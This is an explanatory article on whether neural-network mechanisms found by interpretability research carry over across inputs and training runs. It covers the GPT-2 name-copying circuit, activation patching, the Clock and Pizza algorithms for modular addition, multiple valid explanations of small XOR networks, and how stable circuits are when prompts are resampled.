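# Instance-specific and universal mechanisms in neural networks

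## What it means for a mechanism to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit a body of data, so nobody writes the resulting calculation by hand. Researchers run one trained network on a chosen set of inputs and look for the parts that produce a given answer.

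GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the much-studied sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of that answer to a few parts called attention heads. Three of them, labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and number within the layer, attend to the names in the sentence and copy one into the prediction. They copy names quite generally. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending only to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

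Three heads carry the answer "Mary" in this sentence, but they may not carry the answer in other sentences, and the same model trained again from a new random initialization may not have similar heads.

### Tracing an answer to its parts

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At the last word of the sentence, for example, a head can put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy information from the residual stream there. An MLP block works on one position at a time. After the last of the 12 layers, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit difference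 is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

To find out which heads produce that lead, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. It needs a second sentence that differs in just the respect under study. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, change the giver, so that the ending becomes "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". With invented numbers, a test of head 9.9 goes like this:

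1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference, say +3.
2. Run it on the altered sentence, where the difference is perhaps −3, and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 at the last word with the saved one. All later layers compute with the substitute.
4. Read off the logit difference. A fall from +3 to +1 gives head 9.9 an effect score of −2 on this pair of sentences.

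Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones matter. Wang and colleagues used a stricter variant, path patching, which lets the substitute reach the output directly but not through other heads. Patching their three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it, because those heads normally make the right name less likely.

One can also patch activity from the original sentence into the altered one and see what restores "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments differ. Patching in the altered activity shows what is necessary for the model's answer, while patching in the original activity shows what is enough to restore it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three copying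 heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

The researchers worked backwards from the output to assemble a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a network's behaviour on a task. The circuit has 26 heads and follows a simple algorithm. It finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, and others use this to steer the copying heads away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name. To test the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the full network, the researchers replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full network's logit difference.

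### Other sentences and other training runs

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activation patching supports no claim about inputs unlike those in the experiment. What patching finds also depends on how the sentence is altered. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" locates the parts that represent which name it is. Swapping the order of "Mary" and "John" while John remains the giver keeps the answer the same but changes its position in the sentence, so patching then tests for parts that represent position.

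A small change to the sentence produces results that are hard to reconcile with the published explanation. If a clause such as "Mary was happy" is added before John gives the drink, both names occur twice, and an algorithm that discards repeated names has nothing left to output. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. More surprisingly, the circuit run alone did better than the whole network, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With "Mary" in the sentence three times, the gap widened to 3.17 against 1.23.

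Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. Isolating the circuit cuts the routes from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats but leaves open the route from the second "John", so the isolated circuit has a cue that the full network lacks. When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. The parts carried over, but the old circuit still poorly described what the network does with the new sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines a related question, whether the circuit also explains the model's mistakes. The model makes 640 mistakes on the paper's 60,000 test sentences.

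Whether a mechanism reappears after retraining is a separate question. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks whether two teams that use the same architecture and the same data end up with the same attention heads. Testing one trained model on more sentences cannot answer this. A mechanism might handle every phrasing of the task but exist in only one network, or appear in every retrained network but work for only one phrasing.

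The word "instance" is ambiguous. In machine learning it often means a single input, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses "model instance" for one network with its architecture, starting weights and training data. Using two separate terms helps avoid confusion. A mechanism is input-specific if it describes how a network handles some of a task's inputs but not others. It is run-specific if it holds for one trained network but not for its refits, which are networks trained with the same design and data from a different random start.

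An auditor who uses a circuit as evidence of how a model behaves needs to know whether the circuit also operates on inputs outside the original study. If the circuit is specific to one training run, the evidence may no longer hold after the developer retrains the model, even if nothing else changes. Auditing also takes less work when findings carry over, because each new model then needs a check rather than a new investigation.

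### Three random seeds

Papers often report that a result is stable or unstable "across seeds". A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and an interpretability study may use several seeds for unrelated purposes.

The training seed sets a network's starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data. Changing this seed retrains the network, so it is the only seed relevant to whether a mechanism is specific to one training run.

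The tool seed is the random seed used to train an analysis tool. The usual example of such a tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. In one case, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. Because the language model stayed the same, the differences come from how the tool divides up the model's activity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that the features that don't recur have little effect individually, but as a group reflect low-dimensional structure that does recur.

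The sampling seed selects the prompts that an analysis uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit like the result of an opinion poll. A component e has some true average importance over all pairs of original and altered inputs,

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)],

where S is the effect score on one pair. A study estimates this average from the pairs it happens to draw, and another draw can put a borderline head in or out of the circuit. Published circuits seldom come with error bars.

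These seeds are easy to confuse. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed sets both the starting weights of the sparse autoencoder and the data samples, so the robustness check varies the autoencoder and the samples together but not the language model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the seed determines which randomly chosen heads are switched off as a control. For Pythia 1B, the control came out at 36% with the seed first reported but averaged 8% over eight others, even though the model was not retrained.

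### When two mechanisms count as the same

The strictest standard asks for the same components in the same place: head 9.9 does the copying here, and head 9.9 does it there. Two analyses of one trained network can meet or fail this standard exactly, and the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one analysis selects heads 8.6, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and another selects 7.3, 8.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They share three of the five heads that appear in either list, so their Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no heads in common score 0. A score of 0.6 may seem low here, since each list contains three quarters of the other. Some overlap is also expected by chance, and two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would score about 0.1.

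This standard fails between refits, and a network with one input x and two hidden units can show why. Each unit multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The output y is a weighted sum of the two units' results.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | max(0, 2x) | max(0, x − 1) | y = unit 1 − unit 2 |
| Network B | max(0, x − 1) | max(0, 2x) | y = −unit 1 + unit 2 |

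For x = 3, network A gives 6 − 2 = 4 and network B gives −2 + 6 = 4. They agree for every other x too, because B is A with its units swapped. Yet all six numbers that define the network (two incoming weights, two constants, two outgoing weights) differ between A and B. If we average the two sets of weights, the outgoing weights cancel and the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes permutation symmetry for a hidden layer of any width. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum they contribute, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of d units has d! such orderings, so ten units already allow 3,628,800. *Model Merging* (2026) multiplies these counts across layers to get the total for a network. Attention heads within a layer can also be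 reordered because the layer adds up their outputs, so Trott calls a head's position within its layer arbitrary in the standard design. If a refit of GPT-2 small had its copying head at 9.2, the change of number would mean nothing, but a Jaccard index computed on head labels would still count it as a failure.

Researchers comparing separately trained networks usually count a mechanism as the same if it performs the same function, even if it is in a different place. For example, a researcher defines a copying head as one that attends to earlier names and raises the score of whichever name it attends to, then searches the second network for any head that fits. Trott lists other ways two circuits might correspond, such as when they form during training. Heads with the same function can still play different roles in a task. Tigges and colleagues looked for heads that lower the score of words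 already present in the text. Such heads lower the correct name's score in the original GPT-2 small circuit, but in the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained at several sizes, they help by lowering the wrong name's score.

A still looser standard requires only that the steps of the algorithm match, whichever components carry them out. GPT-2 small contains an example within a single model. Some of its heads detect the repeated "John" by attending to the earlier "John", while others attend to the word after it and reach the same result with help from a further set of heads. Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads started and stopped performing their roles in the name task over the course of training, while the algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although they did not compare refits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes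 structurally distinct circuits that implement one computation.

Networks will meet a looser standard more often, and at the algorithmic level, whether a mechanism carries over depends heavily on how finely one describes its steps. "Output the name that is not the giver" fits any network that gets the task right. "Discard repeated names" is specific enough to test, and its prediction failed when both names appeared twice.

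### The universality hypothesis

Researchers expected separately trained networks to end up with the same internals before they began studying circuits in language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this on four image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starts. All four scored between 58.6% and 58.9% on the ImageNet benchmark. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activity correlated with it best over the validation images. Some pairs correlated almost perfectly. In the first layer, the weakest of these best matches had correlations of only about 0.3, which suggests that some units have no single counterpart in the other network. There were also intermediate cases, in which groups of units spanned a similar space in both networks but divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues later found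 much the same in sparse autoencoders.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a general claim that they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few low-level detectors, for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, recurred in four families of image models. They argued that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for those features in each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

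"Analogous" is imprecise, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles govern the solutions, but the features and circuits that implement them in a given model are somewhat arbitrary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, judged that the evidence supported the weak form and not the strong one, but it relied on Chughtai and colleagues for that judgment.

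The weak form is useful only if someone can describe the family of solutions. Without that description, it is little more than the claim that networks solve the task in some way. Chughtai and colleagues could describe the family because they studied small networks trained on group composition, a mathematical task, and worked out the learned algorithm in full. Even then, they concluded that interpreting a single network was not enough to understand the others.

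## Small networks whose algorithm can be worked out in full

Researchers can compare two mechanisms most reliably when they fully understand both. Nobody understands GPT-2 small that well, and even for one type of sentence, the published circuit does not fully explain the model's answers. A network with one or two layers that has learned a single arithmetic task is easier to understand. The task has a finite set of inputs, so researchers can run all of them, and its solutions are known, so they can check the weights against formulas.

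Much of this work uses modular addition, in which a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p. A clock face does this with p = 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives two numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used p = 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs.

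### Adding on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer does this for p = 113. The method has three steps:

1. The network stores each number as a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, and the network holds the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the points for a and b so that their angles add, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
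3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, one step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. This is the correct answer, since 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The scores for all seven answers at this frequency and the other two are as follows.

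| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.62, which leaves little room for error. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores widens the right answer's lead. A network does not need every frequency, and Nanda and colleagues found that between three and eight were used. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is probably enough to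 give the right answer a clear lead. When they trained networks of several designs on larger and larger p, the number of frequencies grew at about that rate.

The three frequency columns contain the same values in different orders. Renumbering the inputs and answers in the right way turns a circuit at frequency 2 into a circuit at frequency 1. So if one refit uses frequency 2 where another uses frequency 1, a researcher can state exactly how they differ and what they share, which nobody can do for two copying heads in a language model.

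### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into a third, and where every element has another that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects also form a group, because one shuffle followed by another amounts to a third. The order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

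Chughtai and colleagues extended the circle method to every finite group by using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition the matrices are rotations. Modulo 7, for example, rotating by the angle for 3 and then by the angle for 5 is the same as rotating by the angle for 1. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each answer c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. A rotation by angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so for modular addition this score is twice the cosine score.

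Each finite group has a fixed set of irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones. Each irreducible representation gives a separate circuit, and a network can add the scores from any subset of these circuits. For modular addition, choosing a representation means choosing a frequency.

The researchers first analyzed one network trained on the shuffles of five objects. Of its 128 hidden units, 119 used a four-dimensional representation called "standard" and 7 used a one-dimensional one called "sign". The last two never became active. Replacing the units' activity with exact matrix entries reduced the network's loss, its measure of error, by 70%. Removing the standard matrix entries for ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

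They then trained one-hidden-layer MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four training seeds for each combination. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. They concluded that every network used the same general algorithm, but retraining the same architecture on the same group did not always produce the same representations. In 50 training runs on the permutations of five objects, networks usually learned two representations, typically sign and standard. Some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

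Simplicity did not predict well which representations a network would learn. Another four-dimensional representation gives better performance than the standard one for the same total size of weights, yet fewer refits learned it. Networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the others in strict order of dimension. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters. Someone analysing a new refit therefore knows what to look for and can reasonably guess that it learned the sign and standard representations, but still has to check.

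Researchers disagree even about how to describe the family. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found circuits built on cosets instead. A coset is a set of elements that a coarser rule treats alike. For example, grouping the numbers 0 to 5 by their remainder when divided by 3 gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Units that each respond to one coset can together narrow down the answer.

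In Chughtai and colleagues' original measurements, terms for the combined element ab accounted for only 11% of the variation in the activity of units that worked with the standard representation. Terms for a and b separately accounted for 77%, and removing them did not change the loss. These results showed which part of the activity the network used, but researchers could still disagree about how the units produce it.

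### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues called the circle method the Clock and claimed that some networks solve modular addition in another way. They compared two one-layer transformers, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, in which every position receives equal weight regardless of the input. Adding angles requires multiplying cosines and sines, and the network with constant attention lacks the multiplication that normal attention supplies.

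According to Zhong and colleagues, the network instead averages the two points, an algorithm they called the Pizza. The midpoint between 3 and 5 on the circle of seven lies in the direction of 4, at half the summed angle. In general, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the answer, so the network can get the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. It can turn half the angle into the full angle with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which uses only absolute values. These are easy to build from units that replace negative numbers with zero.

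The midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and this weakens the signal. The Pizza score is therefore

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. With p = 7 and k = 1, four pairs with the answer 1 show the effect.

| Pair (a, b) | Clock score for c = 1 | Pizza score for c = 1 |
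|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3, 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2, 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the right answer's score depends almost entirely on a − b and near 1 if the score hardly depends on a − b. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the normal one 0.85. They also measured whether a small change to the stored point for a affects the output in the same way as a small change to the point for b, which should be true of the Pizza but not of the Clock. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with normal attention. When they restricted the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%.

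Restricting the network in this way also revealed an input-specific mechanism. With its main circle alone, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. Three circles together reached 91.4%, because each works on pairs that the others handle badly. An analyst who tested only pairs whose difference one circle handles well could mistake that circle for the whole mechanism.

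The two networks have different designs, so most of the evidence is about design rather than the training seed. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and normal attention and found a clear transition from Pizza to Clock as the share of normal attention rose. The transition came at a higher share in wider networks. The researchers also thought some networks were hybrids that used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

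Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, stored the numbers on circles. In the rest, the points formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### Whether the two algorithms are one

McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 on division by 7, and several leave 10 on division by 13, but only 10 does both. In trained networks, a hidden unit responds to a range of neighbouring numbers on its own renumbered circle, and the right answer is the one on which units of different frequencies agree. This description covers both algorithms, but it leaves out whether a network adds angles or averages points.

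Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a stronger claim in December 2025. They argued that normal and constant attention lead to the same algorithm through geometrically and topologically equivalent representations. Where Zhong and colleagues had concentrated on the outputs, they looked at the hidden units just after attention. They modelled the input to each unit as

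cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the unit most. They then proved that the phases fix the shape formed by the activity of all units at one frequency. If φ = ψ in every unit, the activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle and forms a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases vary independently, the activity keeps the two points apart and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's circle of summed angles cannot occur in either case.

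The measurements mostly agree with the disc. The researchers downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and in each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a frequency group. They also trained hundreds of new networks and compared the distributions of where the units responded most strongly. Normal and constant attention were about 0.03 apart, where 0 means identical distributions. Both were at least 0.17 from a simple network that receives the two numbers side by side and forms a torus. The researchers also counted holes in the shapes across 100 training seeds for each design, and found mostly discs in the first layer for both kinds of attention.

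If normal attention had already added the angles, a circle should appear at the input to the MLP block. Researchers found a disc there in the published Clock network, which is good evidence against part of the Clock explanation.

It is weaker evidence that the two designs compute in the same way from start to finish. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the older measures to their own networks, those with normal and constant attention differed by 0.21 on distance irrelevance and by 0.78 on the similarity of responses to a and b. In the appendix, they call the larger gap a very strong difference but still conclude that the two designs are very close under all metrics. They also report that some units in the networks with normal attention carry an extra term that depends directly on a + b, as if attention did a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires. The two designs also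 had different learning rates and weight penalties, so attention may not be the only cause of the remaining gap.

On this evidence, the Clock and the Pizza look more like two ends of a range than two separate algorithms, which also fits the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suspected. The paper includes the torus network, a third case, in the same family on the grounds that a disc is a flattened projection of a torus. The reply does not restore universality for the task as a whole, because the theorem's cosines require circles and some networks' stored numbers form lines or loops.

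### Every explanation of a tiny network

In the dispute over modular addition, two teams described the same networks differently. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, using networks so small that a computer can list the possible explanations.

The term identifiability comes from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate passes the accepted tests. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations pass every test equally well, however much evidence researchers collect. Two explanations are incompatible if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse and a fine description of the same process count as compatible.

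The researchers' main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They searched for explanations of the network in both of the ways common in the field.

The circuit-first search ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, it listed every way of labelling the units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activity. There were 45,543 labellings in all, an average of 536 per circuit.

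The algorithm-first search started with a formula and looked for units that could hold its intermediate results. XOR can be written in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A placement of intermediate results in units counted as perfect if activation patching on the unit and the same substitution in the formula always gave the same output. The search covered only two formulas, and both had perfect placements, 159 in total.

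In a second XOR network, two explanations remain possible. The output unit takes input from two earlier units, here called P and Q, and can be labeled either "not P" or "Q and not P".

| Inputs | P | Q | "not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The labels disagree only when P and Q are both 0, and no input produces that state, so more data from the task cannot distinguish the labels. An experimenter could force both units to 0 and see what happens, but the circuit-first criteria do not require this. Many of the 45,543 explanations may differ only in such small ways, so the total may overstate the number of substantially different explanations.

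The problem remains under stricter tests. The algorithm-first search intervenes on the units, but in this second network it still accepted four of the 56 formulas for XOR that the researchers listed. For the formula "A or B, but not both", the result of "A or B" could be in either of two units.

The number of explanations rises quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These are undercounts, because the researchers skipped the denser circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, also found that wider hidden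 layers allow more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse weights were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

All of this concerns one network with fixed weights and a complete list of inputs, so neither the training seed nor the sampling seed can explain it. But it complicates comparisons between refits. If two researchers study two refits and publish different circuits, the networks may differ, or the researchers may have picked different explanations that would each fit both networks. Before attributing the difference to the training seed, they would have to show that their method picks the same circuit each time they run it on the same network.

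Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations may be harmless if the goal is only to predict or control the network. It is a bigger problem for anyone who claims that a particular algorithm runs in a particular part of the network.

### From small networks to large ones

Small networks can disprove general claims. One XOR network has two perfect explanations, so passing the usual tests does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. Training the same design 50 times on data from one group shows that the same design and data can produce different representations. These examples cannot show how often either happens in a language model, where circuit analyses are also unstable but nobody can list all the alternatives.

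These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far wider than the networks Méloux and colleagues studied and have also learned far more tasks. In their experiments, wider networks had more explanations, but networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer, with the decline levelling off after four gates. The largest network they examined classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones. They searched its last few layers, which are only three units wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that the problem may not extend to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear has to show why.

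Toy tasks also train a network on a single skill, which a large model would learn alongside many others. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August or which day comes five days after Wednesday. Small networks trained separately on addition modulo 12 and modulo 7 would each have to learn their own mechanism, whereas Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The evidence for this shared mechanism comes from one trained model, and training the model again might produce a different way of solving the same questions.

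## Repeating the analysis on one trained model

A circuit search in one of the tiny XOR networks could return any of dozens of perfect answers. Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a language model, but a researcher can repeat the search on the same weights with other prompts or settings and measure how much the result changes. That variation is the noise level for any comparison between models. If two analyses of one network usually agree on 72 of 100 connections, the same agreement between the circuits of two refits is no evidence that the refits learned different things.

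### How much a connection's importance varies

Three of the four researchers behind the XOR study measured this noise in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Their circuits consist of edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. For an edge e, a sentence x and an altered sentence x′, they define the effect score as

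S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)).

Mₑ(x) is the signal that the edge carries when the model runs on x, and Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The first term is Y with the signal from x′ patched in, and the second is Y in the ordinary run. A circuit study estimates this score's average, μ(e), from the pairs in its dataset.

Computing the score again for one fixed pair gives the same number, so the score varies because sentences differ. The researchers computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on two tasks, the name task and Greater-Than, in which the model is given a sentence about a war that began in a certain year and has to complete it with a later year. An edge's standard deviation across inputs was often close to half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of −2 would typically score between −1 and −3. The paper's discussion of this result mentions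 only the name task, but the graph beside it shows Greater-Than, and the graph for names is in the appendix.

Computing exact scores for 100 pairs takes about 6.5 million runs of GPT-2 small, at two runs per edge for each pair. Most circuit studies therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in the edge's signal, then multiplies this slope by the full change that patching would make. One gradient calculation gives the slopes for all edges.

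The approximation fails when the slope changes between the original and patched values. Suppose the output is max(0, m), where m is the edge's signal, and patching would move m from −1 to 3. The true effect is 3. Several versions of the method sample the slope at different points and give different answers.

| Method | Slopes it uses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0, at the starting point | 0 × 4 = 0 |
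| Clean-corrupted | 0 and 1, at the two ends | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), four steps | 0, 1, 1 and 1, along the way | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |

In GPT-2 small, EAP scores varied more than the exact scores on both tasks, and the standard deviation of an edge's score often exceeded its mean. Some of the variation in a circuit study therefore comes from how the network treats different sentences, and the rest comes from EAP's approximation.

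The researchers conclude that finding stable circuits from a limited sample is precarious. The spread across sentences does not show this by itself, because averaging reduces its effect. With 100 pairs, a standard deviation of half the mean gives the average an uncertainty of 5%, and one equal to the mean gives 10%. An edge that matters far more than the others will pass the cutoff almost every time.

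Edges near the cutoff are less likely to get the same result when the analysis is repeated. If a study keeps edges with an average effect above 0.100, an edge with a true average of 0.105 and an uncertainty of 10% will miss the cutoff about three times in ten. An edge with a true average of 0.095 and the same uncertainty will be kept about three times in ten. Among thousands of edges, many can have nearly the same average, so a small change in the averages changes which edges are kept.

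### Circuits from resampled prompts

To see how much the list changes, the researchers used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for estimating how much a result depends on the sample. They drew prompts at random from a dataset, returning each one to the pool after drawing it, until they had a new dataset of the same size. Some prompts appear several times in the new dataset, and roughly a third don't appear at all. They made 100 such datasets, ran the whole circuit search on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions. In a third task, verb agreement, the model has to produce the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

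Averaged over models and tasks, the Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share s edges have a Jaccard index of s/(200 − s), so 0.561 corresponds to about 72 shared edges and 0.79 to about 88. Two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would share fewer than one on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. Still, more than a quarter of the edges differ between bootstrap datasets.

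| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
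| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The three averages cover different tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. On the five rows with all three measurements, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43, compared with 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. GPT-2 small's perfect score on verb agreement comes from circuits with a single edge. The Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small, and instruction training made little consistent difference.

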